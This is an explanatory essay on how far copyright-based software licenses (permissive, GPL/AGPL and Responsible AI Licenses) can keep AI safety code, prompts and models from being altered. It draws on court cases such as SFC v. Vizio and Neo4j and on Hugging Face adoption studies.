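# Software licenses as a means of governing AI safety techniques

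## What a license can control

A software license sets the terms on which a program's owner lets others copy, change and distribute it. Programmers have used licenses for decades, and AI developers now attach them to work meant to make AI systems safer. Some hope that the terms will stop others from misusing that work or removing its safeguards. How far a license can do this depends partly on its wording but mostly on copyright law, which in the United States took its present shape in 1976, long before developers began publishing language models.

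Developers publish several kinds of safety artifacts, which are concrete things that implement a safety technique. A safety scaffold is code around a model that filters, monitors or limits what the model does. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's messages. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and an evaluation tool is software or data for testing a model's abilities or safety. The technique is the method that an artifact implements, such as having a second model read each reply before the user sees it. The law treats artifacts and techniques very differently.

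Suppose a lab publishes a package containing monitoring code, a system prompt and a set of test questions. The code runs several checks on a model's replies, one of which holds back any reply that seems to contain private personal data. A company downloads the package and finds that this check slows its product and annoys customers with false alarms, so it deletes the check and deploys the rest.

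### Expression and method

Copyright gives an author a short list of exclusive rights. Under the U.S. Code's *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* section, only the owner may reproduce a work, distribute copies to the public or prepare derivative works, or authorize someone else to do so. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 17* describe a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation or an abridgment. A substantially modified program would normally qualify. A license is permission to do something that copyright reserves to the owner. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which encourages AI developers to make more use of licenses, notes that licensors cannot grant more than they have the power to confer. Where the owner has no exclusive right, nobody needs a license.

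The leading case on the limits of those rights concerns bookkeeping. In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book that explained a new way of keeping accounts, with a whole day, week or month of entries on one page or two facing pages. The book included blank forms for using the system. Baker sold account books that used much the same system with different columns and headings. Selden's side won in the lower court, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Baker v. Selden*, decided in its October 1879 term. The Court held that nobody else could reprint Selden's explanation, but that "any person may practise and use the art itself". It added that if people cannot use a method without drawing similar lines and headings, they are free to draw them.

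Congress later wrote the same division into section 102(b) of the copyright statute, which denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", among other things. The 1976 House report, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, says that copyright in software covers the programmer's expression but not the processes or methods "embodied in the program". The rule has not changed since. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024), a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, restates it and cites a 2021 Supreme Court decision.

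The lab's copyright covers the monitoring code its programmers wrote, but not the practice of screening replies for personal data. A company that studies the package and then writes its own monitor, with or without that check, needs no license as long as it does not follow the lab's code too closely. Under the reasoning in *Baker*, the company may even be allowed to copy a very short check that nobody could sensibly write another way, though how short it must be is debatable.

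Copyright protection is less certain for the other parts of the package. If the lab gathered its test questions from existing material, the set is a compilation, and copyright covers only what the lab contributed, such as an original selection or arrangement. Whether copyright protects a system prompt is less settled. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley doubt that it protects model weights at all, though this package does not include any. They add that an open-source or copyleft license loses most of its meaning without copyright in the licensed material.

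Patents can cover methods. An inventor who wants exclusive rights in a technique must have it examined by the Patent Office, as the Supreme Court noted in *Baker*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 31* likewise refers inventors to patents, which are available "under certain circumstances". A lab with a patent on a monitoring method could require even a company that wrote all its own code to take a license.

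### Permissive, copyleft and behavioral-use licenses

A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use if the user keeps the copyright and license notices. The user may change the program, sell it and keep the changes secret.

A copyleft license requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to keep it under the same license and provide the source code. *What is Copyleft?*, by the GNU Project, the free-software group behind the best-known copyleft license, explains why. If programmers put a program in the public domain, a middleman can modify it and sell the result as a closed product, without the freedom the programmers meant users to have. The project therefore claims copyright first, then gives everyone the right to use, modify and redistribute the program as long as the terms stay unchanged. Copyleft relies on copyright, though it is sometimes mistaken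 for giving it up. Programmers who gave up their copyright could not hold the middleman to any terms.

The group's main license is the *GNU General Public License*, or GPL, whose third version dates from 2007. Most of its duties begin when somebody passes a copy on, which the license calls conveying. Section 2 allows people to make and run, "without conditions", versions that they do not convey, so long as their license otherwise remains in force. They may also give the program to a contractor to modify or run solely on their behalf. A company that alters a GPL program and keeps it on its own servers therefore does not have to release the source code, even if millions of people use the resulting service. The GNU Project wrote a variant, the Affero GPL or AGPL, that requires a company offering the public a service built on a modified version to release the source of that version.

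The newest type of license has behavioral-use clauses, which forbid specific uses such as surveillance or disinformation. Contractor and colleagues favor these licenses, arguing that ethical guidelines for AI are not enforceable and legislation is slow, whereas a developer can attach a license today that sets out their own view of how others should use the work. Several of these researchers belong to the group behind the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of licenses whose use restrictions each recipient must pass on to the next. They acknowledge that enforcement falls to the owner or someone the owner designates, and that an owner who is not prepared to go to court or arbitration should not expect much from the clauses.

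### Conditions, covenants and strangers to the contract

Whether breaking a license term infringes copyright depends on whether the term is a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who breaks one may be copying or modifying the software without permission. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it is a matter for contract law.

The difference decided the copyright claim in the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Blizzard runs World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, and its terms of use forbade bots. MDY sold a bot called Glider that played the early levels for the customer. Blizzard argued that players who ran Glider exceeded their license, and so infringed copyright whenever their computers copied the game into memory to run it. MDY would then be liable for encouraging the infringement. The district court agreed.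 The appeals court rejected the argument but held MDY liable on a separate ground, for selling a tool that got past Blizzard's bot-detection software.

Blizzard's bot ban appeared under the heading "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but nothing in the text made the license depend on obeying it, and under the Delaware contract law that governed the agreement, courts read doubtful terms as covenants. Better drafting would not have been enough, because the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the breach also involves one of the owner's exclusive rights. It borrowed another appeals court's example of a license to make one copy of a book on the understanding that the licensee will not read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes, but one who reads the last ten pages only breaks the contract, because copyright includes no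 right to control reading. Glider did not alter or copy the game's software, so its users did not infringe by breaking the bot ban. A player who broke Blizzard's separate ban on derivative works would have infringed.

The judges worried that Blizzard's theory would let any software owner turn "any disfavored conduct" into copyright infringement by prohibiting it in a license condition. A behavioral-use clause comes close to doing this. A ban on using a program for disinformation concerns what people do with the program's output, and it is hard to see which exclusive right covers that. A ban on distributing a modified version without its safeguards looks stronger on the same reasoning, since modifying and distributing are both exclusive rights of the copyright owner. Courts in other parts of the country need not follow the Ninth Circuit, so neither point is certain to hold nationwide.

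A copyright owner may recover much more for infringement than for breach of contract. Contract damages are generally limited to the actual loss, and a lab that gave its package away would struggle to show that a deleted check cost it any money. For infringement, as the court noted, the owner can claim the infringer's profits or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, and can also seek an injunction and attorneys' fees.

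Copyright also binds people who never agreed to any terms, whereas contracts "generally affect only their parties", as the court put it, quoting an earlier case. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a competitor who trains on model outputs that a user posted online. The competitor has made no promise to the model's developer. They add that some American courts will not enforce even a signed promise if it effectively forbids copying that copyright law allows.

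### Spreading a technique, freezing it, or showing the changes

People propose licenses as a safety measure for different purposes. A lab may want its technique to spread, so that as many companies as possible monitor their models. It may want others to leave its safeguards unchanged. Or it may accept that others will change them and want the changes to be visible.

A permissive license is the natural choice for spreading a safety technique, because it gives a company's lawyers the least to object to. The Free Software Foundation promotes copyleft, but Wikipedia's *Copyleft* records the foundation's advice that free copying matters more than copyleft where "widespread use of the code is vital" to its cause. But the lab then gives up any say over what companies do to the code afterwards, so a technique can spread widely in a weakened form.

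Keeping a safeguard unaltered is much harder, and none of the standard license types is designed for it. Permissive and copyleft licenses both grant the right to modify. Behavioral-use clauses typically forbid particular uses, and the company in the example may be using its model for something harmless. The lab would need a term that restricts the alteration itself. It could forbid modification of the code, a restriction that Contractor and colleagues count among the common ones in software licenses. They also cite a proposal for robot licenses that would make a kill switch compulsory, and the lab could similarly require users to keep a named feature. California's AI Transparency Act mandates a term of this kind. According to Henderson and Lemley, AI providers must require licensees by contract to preserve a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, and must revoke the license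 within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled that ability. A flat ban on modification has a drawback, because it also prevents repairs. A researcher who found that the lab's personal-data check missed half of what it should catch could not publish a corrected version without first asking the lab.

Copyleft suits a lab that wants changes to be visible. Under the GNU General Public License, anyone who distributes a modified version must mark it as changed and make the source code available. A customer or an outside researcher can then find a safety check that was removed, but only if they compare the two versions. Apache 2.0 also requires a notice on changed files, but a company can ship the program without its source, so someone who reads the notice has little to inspect.

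### The deleted check

A case like the lab's raises four questions: what is protected, what triggers the duty, who can enforce it, and what the remedy is. The code as written is protected, but it is less certain that the test set and the prompt are. What triggers the duty depends on the license and on where the company runs the package.

| License on the package | Company runs it on its own servers | Company ships it to customers |
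|---|---|---|
| MIT | No duty beyond keeping the notices | Same |
| GPL | No duty to disclose anything | Must supply source code, mark the changes and keep the license |
| AGPL | Must release the modified source if the public uses the service | Same duties as under the GPL |
| License with a term against removing the check | Breach of contract if the company agreed to the term; perhaps infringement, if the term is a condition and the deletion involves an exclusive right | Same, with a stronger claim of infringement because the company is also distributing copies |

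Generally, only the lab, as owner, or someone it designates can enforce the license. People whose personal data leaks because the check is gone may have claims under other laws, but they are not parties to the license. The lab also has to discover the violation, and a company that runs the package in-house leaves very little evidence of one.

Even if the lab wins, it may not get the check restored. If the company ships the package under the GPL and hides its changes, a court could make it stop or pay damages, but the company could then comply just by publishing the source. If the license forbids removing the check, the lab could ask for more, but the company could easily weaken the lab's position by leaving every line of code in place and setting the check's threshold so high that it never fires. The company would then not have made a modified version of the code, and if it ran the package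 only on its own servers, it would look much more like a Glider user than like someone who made a hundred copies of the book.

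## How the GPL has been enforced

Copyright owners have gone to court over open-source licenses since the early 2000s. Most of the disputes concern routers, televisions and other consumer devices, but a company that shipped a copyleft safety scaffold without releasing the source code for its changes would face the same kind of claim. The past cases are a fair guide to what the scaffold's owner could expect to get and how long it would take.

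### Suits by copyright owners

Robert Jacobsen, a physics professor, ran an open-source software project for model railroads. A competitor, Matthew Katzer, sold a product containing files from the project without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. The project's license, the Artistic License, required all three. It requires less than the GPL does, but the dispute depended on whether such terms are conditions or covenants, which matters for both licenses. The district court read them as covenants and refused an injunction under copyright law.

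In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, disagreed. The Artistic License used the word "conditions" for its terms and let people copy the files "provided that" they complied, a phrase that usually indicates a condition under California law. The judges added that programmers who charge nothing can still have an economic interest in how others use their work. Jacobsen still did not get his injunction right away, because the trial judge found he had not shown irreparable harm. Katzer settled in 2010, paying $100,000 and agreeing to stop using the files.

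American suits over the GPL itself had begun a year before the appeal. Many concerned BusyBox, a compact set of standard tools that manufacturers build into small devices. In September 2007, two of its developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley, filed the first US suit to enforce the GPL, against the device maker Monsoon Multimedia, according to FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025). Monsoon settled in about six weeks, agreeing to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, tell earlier customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Several other companies settled on similar terms.

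In December 2009 Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces licenses for open-source projects, sued 14 vendors, including Best Buy, Samsung and Westinghouse Digital Electronics. Westinghouse was winding up its business and stopped responding. In 2010 a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment against it for $90,000 in damages and nearly $48,000 in legal costs. She also barred the company from distributing BusyBox and ordered it to hand over its remaining televisions that contained the program. Because nobody argued the other side, the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would go.

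Landley wrote in 2012 that, as far as he knew, about a dozen suits had not added a line of code to BusyBox. By then he was developing Toybox, a permissively licensed replacement that Google later adopted for Android. A lab that puts its monitoring code under copyleft should expect some companies to look for a substitute too, or to have an AI system write one.

European courts have also enforced the GPL. In 2013, a Hamburg court ruled against Fantec, which sold media players, because the source code it had published lacked a firewall component that was in the players. Fantec's supplier had assured it that the code was complete, but the court held that Fantec should have checked for itself. It ordered Fantec to pay legal costs and a €5,100 penalty that the company had promised after an earlier violation. A mismatch like this in a safety scaffold could be worse than publishing nothing, because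 researchers would be studying checks that the product does not run.

The French telecom company Orange paid far more. It had used Lasso, a login library by the small firm Entr'Ouvert, in a government web portal without meeting the GPL's terms. Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. The lower courts said it could sue only for breach of contract, but France's highest civil court overturned that in 2022. In February 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal awarded Entr'Ouvert €500,000 for lost earnings, along with smaller sums. Entr'Ouvert had earnings to lose because it also sold commercial licenses to Lasso, unlike a lab that only gives its code away.

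These courts awarded money or ordered a company to stop distributing. Companies released source code mainly in settlements, when they preferred publishing it to withdrawing a product. A copyright owner therefore has leverage over a company that is still selling a product, but almost none over one that has stopped, like Westinghouse.

### A customer sues Vizio

In October 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio as a customer. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases over version 2 of the GPL (GPLv2), according to the law firm DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026). Vizio's sets run on Linux and other programs under GPLv2 or the LGPL, a related license for software libraries. The Conservancy wanted to build a version of the television's operating system that did not track viewers for advertising.

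The Conservancy had already spent three years asking for the code. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* traces the exchange from the court papers. A Conservancy employee bought a television in March 2018 and found no source code with it. The Conservancy complained in August, Vizio promised the code by the end of the year, and a first version arrived in January 2019. Nobody could compile it into a working program. Vizio eventually sent six versions, and the Conservancy answered with six reports. By the Conservancy's account, none of the versions fully compiled. Vizio last wrote in January 2020. The Conservancy had received its first report about Vizio's televisions in 2012, according to a talk by its director of compliance (Gingrich, in *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*).

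Software Freedom Conservancy is suing for the code rather than for money. Its *Current Status of Vizio Case* describes the demand as one for specific performance, a court order that Vizio do what the license requires.

Vizio argued that only a copyright holder could bring such a claim, because federal copyright law displaces state contract claims that assert the same right, and it moved the case to federal court on that ground. In May 2022 Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to state court. According to PPC Land, she reasoned that copyright lets an owner stop others from copying but gives nobody a right to receive source code, and she called such a right "the very opposite" of the owner's exclusive rights. The promise to supply source code was an "extra element" that took the claim outside copyright. Karen Sandler, the Conservancy's director, welcomed the decision and said that many open-source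 lawyers wrongly treat copyleft licenses as only copyright licenses (LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022)).

Staton's reasoning is a problem for copyright owners, though, because she called the source-code duty a covenant, "actionable only under breach of contract". GPLv2 allows distribution "provided that" the distributor supplies the source or a written offer of it, and the Federal Circuit had held in *Jacobsen* that those words create a condition. If other judges followed Staton, the BusyBox developers and owners like them could lose the injunctions and statutory damages that make companies settle. But she was deciding only which court should hear the case, so owners can still readily argue that the duty is a condition.

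Back in state court, Judge Sandy Leal also rejected the preemption defense. That left the question of whether a customer can enforce a license between Vizio and the programmers. In California an outsider may enforce a contract if the outsider would benefit from it, if the parties had a motivating purpose to provide that benefit, and if enforcement fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the third condition.

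In her order in the Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2024), Leal found evidence on both sides. The license requires distributors to make sure that recipients "receive or can get the source code". But the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, had said on its website that only the copyright holder, or someone assigned the copyright, could enforce it. The Conservancy's own president, Bradley Kühn, had written much the same in 2012. The foundation's director has since testified that other people should be able to enforce the license too, but Leal did not think this resolved the conflict. A lab that wants customers or outside auditors to be able to enforce its license could avoid most of this argument by giving them that right in the text.

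The Conservancy's second theory was that Vizio had entered into a direct contract with it. Through a menu on its televisions, Vizio offers to provide source code on request for a processing fee, and the Conservancy's systems administrator accepted that offer in a customer-service chat in April 2023. In a tentative ruling of December 4, 2025, the Orange County Superior Court agreed that this had created a contract, under which Vizio owed the Conservancy the complete source code for one television model. Leal rejected the broader claim on behalf of purchasers, largely because the Conservancy had already litigated it. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) warns that such rulings only indicate which way a judge is leaning before the hearing.

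In February 2026 Leal sent both theories to trial, according to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, an analysis by another law firm, Baker Botts. She found that the parties still disagreed about who requested the source code and when. The firm adds that the Conservancy will have to prove harm as well as a breach, which may be difficult for a nonprofit that is not seeking money.

The court took the trial off its January 2026 calendar because an older case needed the time (Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). The next date was August 10, and in June the Software Freedom Conservancy listed the trial as running until August 19 (Washington (2026), in *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*). The trial seems to have been delayed again, since the Conservancy now lists the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026",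 and there is no report of a verdict. More than eight years after the Conservancy bought the first television, no American court has decided whether a customer can enforce the GPL.

### Source code without the keys

Vizio did win one point outright. GPLv2 defines source code to include "the scripts used to control compilation and installation of the executable". On December 23, 2025, Leal granted Vizio's request for a ruling that this definition did not oblige it to provide whatever a customer would need to install modified software on the same television and keep the set working properly. Her order in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), in the Orange County Superior Court, requires source code that people can obtain and revise "for use in other applications". She reasoned that the drafters could easily have written a right of reinstallation if they had wanted one.

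DLA Piper notes that GPLv3 requires anyone who distributes covered software in certain consumer products to supply the information needed to install modified versions, including authorization keys, but Linux has stayed on GPLv2.

The two sides disagree about how much the ruling decided. Vizio argues that a manufacturer under GPLv2 must share code but may lock the device, and both law firms' summaries broadly follow this argument. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) responds that nobody had asked for the television to "function properly" after a change. The Conservancy accepts that Vizio's own television app might stop working, but it still expects the installation scripts and a Linux system that runs.

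The court file does not entirely support this. Leal's order quotes an earlier written answer in which the Conservancy asked for files that would let a skilled person install the program on the same device with "all features of the original program" retained. The Conservancy could say that "program" there means the Linux software and not the whole television, but Vizio had reason to want a ruling. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, adds that the complaint describes benefits, such as removing the tracking and keeping old sets working, that owners can have only if the television accepts their software. He notes that Leal did not rule on the narrower claim and doubts that it would fare any better.

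Device locks matter for safety because they can stop a device from running altered safety code, which copyleft cannot do. On Leal's reading of GPLv2, a company could publish a household robot's safety code under that license and still build the robot to refuse any altered version. In the discussion under Corbet's article, an engineer who had worked on potentially dangerous products doubted that owners would test their changes as thoroughly as manufacturers do. She suggested keeping the safety functions locked and opening up the rest. If the locked part were under GPLv3, the license would prohibit much of this locking on a consumer robot.

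This kind of lock protects a safeguard only against customers, because the manufacturer holds the key and can weaken the code in its next update.

### What triggers the duty to disclose

If Vizio owes source code, it is because it sold televisions with the programs installed. GPLv2 covers "copying, distribution and modification" and requires anyone who distributes a program in executable form to supply the source. If Vizio had run the same software on its own servers and sent only the pictures to customers, those customers would have had no claim to the source.

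Purely internal use is exempt for the same reason. The license protects the freedom of people who receive a copy, and nobody outside the company has received one. The Artistic License that Jacobsen used makes a similar allowance for modified versions that stay within one organization.

Much of the AI industry uses software privately without distributing it. A company that runs a chatbot usually sends its customers text and keeps the scaffold to itself. The AGPL's network-use rule covers some of these services, but not a lab that uses a model only for its own research. If the lab switched off a copyleft monitor while its model was running experiments, it would not have to share the code with anyone.

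Within a product, the duty also covers only the licensed program and works based on it, not independent programs that the company ships alongside. A company could ship a lab's monitor unchanged and add a separate program that lets some replies bypass it. The source code it published for the monitor would look intact. Whether a court would treat the second program as independent depends on how closely the two work together. DLA Piper notes that the same issue could decide how much of its proprietary code Vizio has to release.

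Where the duty to publish source code applies, the published code can reveal that a company deleted a safety check, but nobody can require the company to restore it, because the GPL guarantees the right to delete it. The Conservancy is relying on the same right against Vizio, and one of its aims is to let owners remove the tracking that supports Vizio's advertising and data business. That business made nearly $300 million in gross profit in 2022, compared with $15 million from hardware, according to the complaint as reported by PPC Land.

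Exposure is also less useful if it comes late. Monsoon's quick settlement shows that it need not take years, but a company that resists can delay it until the product is obsolete. That is more likely with AI models, which developers replace much faster than households replace televisions.

### Adding a restriction to a copyleft license

A lab might try to get around this by publishing its scaffold under the GPL with an added sentence that forbids disabling the safety checks. The GPL mostly rules out such extra terms. GPLv2 forbids a distributor to impose "further restrictions" on recipients. The Conservancy also argues that Vizio broke this rule by making customers accept arbitration and give up class actions.

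GPLv3 keeps the rule and lists six kinds of additional term that an owner may attach, on matters such as warranties, attribution and trademarks. Any other added restriction counts as a further restriction, and someone who receives the program with one attached "may remove that term". The list does not include a ban on disabling safety checks or on using the program for surveillance. The owner may require people to mark modified versions as different from the original, and may withhold the right to use its name and trademarks. The lab could therefore stop a company from passing off a monitor whose core functions had been removed as the lab's own product, but the license offers a safeguard little protection beyond that.

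In 2018, the database company Neo4j added a forbidden restriction to the license for software whose copyright it owned. It had published its Enterprise Edition under the AGPL, which has the same rule as GPLv3, and it added the Commons Clause, which forbids selling the software or services based substantially on it. John Mark Suhy, who ran the consulting firm PureThink, worked with others on a competing version called ONgDB. They removed the clause, citing the sentence in the AGPL that lets recipients remove further restrictions, and advertised ONgDB as a free and open-source version of Neo4j's product.

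Neo4j sued, and a federal judge in California ruled in its favor. He read the rule as binding people who pass the program on, but not the owner, who may license its own work on any terms. On that reading, Suhy had no right to remove the clause, and the advertising was false. The Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against the advertising in 2022, in an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. After a trial on the remaining claims, the district judge awarded Neo4j $597,000 in 2024. Suhy appealed again, and in 2025 the Free Software Foundation filed a brief arguing that the license's plain text allows recipients to remove such terms.

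The foundation's reading fits the text better. The sentence covers a program that comes with a notice combining the license and a further restriction, and the owner is the person most likely to have written such a notice. The district judge also has a point, since it is odd to hold that an owner who plainly wrote a restriction also gave everyone permission to ignore it. But Neo4j created that conflict by adding the restriction to a license that contained the permission.

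A lab that wrote all the code itself can avoid the risk by writing its own license with a clear term against removing the checks. That license would not be the GPL, and other people could not combine the code with GPL programs and distribute the two as one work. If the scaffold already contains other people's GPL code, the lab cannot add the term without their agreement. Nobody could realistically collect that agreement for a project like Linux, which by one estimate had 20,000 or more contributors by 2020.

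### Copyleft for trained models

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine, Novelli and colleagues, 2025) proposes another extension of copyleft, an open-source license that would require anyone who trains a generative model on the licensed code to release the model on open terms too. Its supporters hope it will give programmers more control over their work, encourage open AI development and discourage "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open while withholding important parts of it. They accept that open models are easier to misuse than open-source programs, and say the license would need regulation alongside it.

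A company needs the owner's permission to distribute a modified program, but it is much less clear that it needs permission to train a model on the code. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use, though one of the judges thought that plaintiffs with better evidence of market harm would often win. If training is fair use, a company can ignore the license and train on the code. The owner would then have to show that the company had agreed to the terms as a contract, which is difficult when the code is on a public website.

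Even if the license were enforceable, it would be an odd choice for safety work. It would force companies to publish their models, and anyone with a model's weights can train it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. It could also discourage companies from using safety data. Suppose a lab published, under this license, thousands of examples that teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. A company with a valuable closed model would have to give the model away to use them, so it would almost certainly train on something else or skip that training.

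## The adoption of Responsible AI Licenses

Responsible AI Licenses ban certain uses of a model. Like copyleft licenses, they require users to pass on their restrictions, so the bans still apply as people copy, retrain and resell the model. Developers have released tens of thousands of models under these licenses since 2022, although several prominent companies have gone back to permissive licenses.

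### From a proposal to Stable Diffusion

The first RAILs date from 2018, according to the RAIL Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*. The Initiative, a group of volunteers, offered two sample licenses, one for the end users of an application and one for source code.

In 2022, Contractor and colleagues suggested basing license restrictions on a system's known weaknesses. One of their sample clauses forbids using a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States to make forecasts for anywhere else. Another forbids using an image-captioning model that works badly in low light to identify things for visually impaired people. Clauses this narrow let users work out in advance whether a planned use is allowed. The paper also discusses a much looser clause from the license of the data format JSON, which says the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". It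 notes that most users could convince themselves that they comply.

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, brought Responsible AI Licenses to large models with BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's license is dated May 19, 2022. In August the collaboration published a version for any model, the BigScience Open RAIL-M License (2022).

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released the same month, used an adapted version of BigScience's license. According to the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, the adaptation dropped the bans on publishing machine-generated content without disclosing that a machine made it and on impersonating people without their consent, for which BigScience had given deepfakes as the example. These bans were among the most important for Stable Diffusion because image generators make both uses easy.

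### The banned uses and the duty to pass them on

BigScience's general license lists 13 banned uses in an attachment. They include breaking any applicable law, exploiting minors, spreading false information in order to harm others, harassment, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Otherwise the license is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, and anyone may copy, modify and sell the model without paying.

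Under a Responsible AI License, every later license for the model or its derivatives must include at least the same restrictions, according to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. For example, a company might retrain a model released under BigScience's license and sell it in a customer-service chatbot. The company may use its own commercial terms, but its contract with each buyer must include the license's 13 restrictions, and it must give the buyer a copy of the license.

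This duty goes further than the GPL's. BigScience counts hosting a model for remote users as distribution, so a company cannot escape the duty by keeping the model on its own servers. The license also treats a model as a derivative if someone trained it on the original's output to perform similarly, a method called distillation. The distillation clause would be hard to enforce against people who find the outputs online.

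The duty to pass on the use restrictions has a firmer legal basis than the restrictions themselves. The license lets a company distribute the model "provided that" it meets certain conditions, the same wording as in *Jacobsen*, but the restrictions begin "You agree not to use", which sounds like a promise. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the World of Warcraft case, a company that used the model for harassment might only be in breach of contract, while a company that sold copies for harmless purposes without including the restrictions could be infringing copyright.

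Any infringement claim assumes that copyright covers model weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does, as does a lawyer who reviewed the licenses for SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools. If accused of violating a RAIL on a model, the lawyer would probably argue first that using a model requires no license.

The biggest safety gap is that none of the 13 bans concerns safeguards. The license expressly allows people to retrain the model, so a developer could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and publish the result, as long as its license kept the bans. Someone who used the altered model to commit a crime would break the license, but the developer who altered it probably would not.

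One clause that could have helped with unforeseen safety problems reserves the licensor's right to restrict or update the model remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience intended the clause for critical failures, but some users feared that they would have to install every update, even a worse one. The SonarSource review predicted that many companies would object to outside control of their running systems even more than to the ethical terms. A later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the duty to update. BigCode, a project that builds code-writing models, also revised BigScience's text, partly to answer companies' concerns, according to the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023). In any case, a licensor has no practical way to update weights downloaded to a private computer.

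The RAIL Initiative marks the variants with letters: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. The prefix "Open" means the item is free and people may relicense it if they keep the restrictions. Some other RAILs allow only research. A lab licensing a safety scaffold would need the S version, since BigScience's model license does not apply its restrictions to the accompanying code. But SonarSource's reviewer noticed that the S version, unlike the M version, granted no patent license. A company could then be allowed to copy the scaffold's code but not to use a patented method in it.

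### How many models carry a RAIL

The main evidence on adoption comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, where uploaders can label each model with a license. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, several of whom belong to the RAIL Initiative, counted these labels in January 2024 for *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). They found that the number of models under RAILs rose from 209 in September 2022 to 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. RAILs were by then the second most common type of license on the site by number of models, behind Apache 2.0, but fourth by downloads.

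Those 41,700 labels reflect a smaller number of separate decisions to restrict a model's use, because anyone who publishes a retrained version of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions. One popular release can therefore produce thousands of labels. RAILs were most common among text-to-image models, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) repeated their count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examining 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAILs covered 12.1% of the licensed models, while open-source licenses such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL covered 61.5%. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that 19.0% of licensed models had an "ML license", its term for a license written for machine learning, often with restrictions on use.

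| Study | Date of data | Licensed models | What the researchers counted | Number and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | January 2024 | 174,163 | RAILs | 41,700 (24.0%) |
| Jewitt and colleagues | April 2025 | 605,367 | "ML licenses" | 114,797 (19.0%) |
| McDuff and colleagues | May 2025 | Almost 650,000 | RAILs | About 78,000 (12.1%) |

McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, but the RAIL share of licensed models fell by half in 16 months. The number of RAIL models nearly doubled, while the number of licensed models almost quadrupled. That share also excludes more than a million models with no license label. When these are included, RAIL models make up less than 5% of all models on the site.

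The two 2025 figures also have different denominators, but that explains little of the gap. Dividing Jewitt and colleagues' 114,797 models by 650,000 instead of 605,367 would still give a share of almost 18%. Most of the gap must come from what each team counted. The "ML license" category probably includes licenses that companies wrote for their own models, such as Meta's for Llama and Google's for Gemma, which a count of RAIL labels would miss.

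A smaller study looked at what people restrict when they can choose. The RAIL Initiative put a license generator online in March 2024. Users pick the type of license, what it covers, and any of 15 optional clauses to add to 10 compulsory ones. McDuff and colleagues counted 308 licenses made in 14 months, excluding obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code, which somewhat surprised the researchers because earlier licenses of this kind had mostly applied to models. Users chose the fewest restrictions for code. The most popular optional clause, which prohibits intentionally deceiving people, appeared in only 25% of the licenses.

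These users had sought out a website that promotes RAILs, so their behavior is weak evidence about programmers in general. Generating a license is also easier than publishing something under it. Still, the result suggests that some developers want to restrict how others use their code, as a lab with a safety scaffold would need to do.

### License drift

License terms can disappear as work passes from one developer to the next. Researchers call this license drift, and Jewitt and colleagues tried to measure it from datasets to models to applications. For the last step, they searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for Python files that named any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that the code ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment, then scanned each project for licenses.

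The researchers found 362,424 links between a model and a project, and classed 128,568 of them, or 35.5%, as violations of the model's license. Most of these paired a model under an ML license with a project under a permissive one. When a model had an ML license, the project using it had the same type of license only 0.4% of the time. They describe this as a near-total collapse in compliance.

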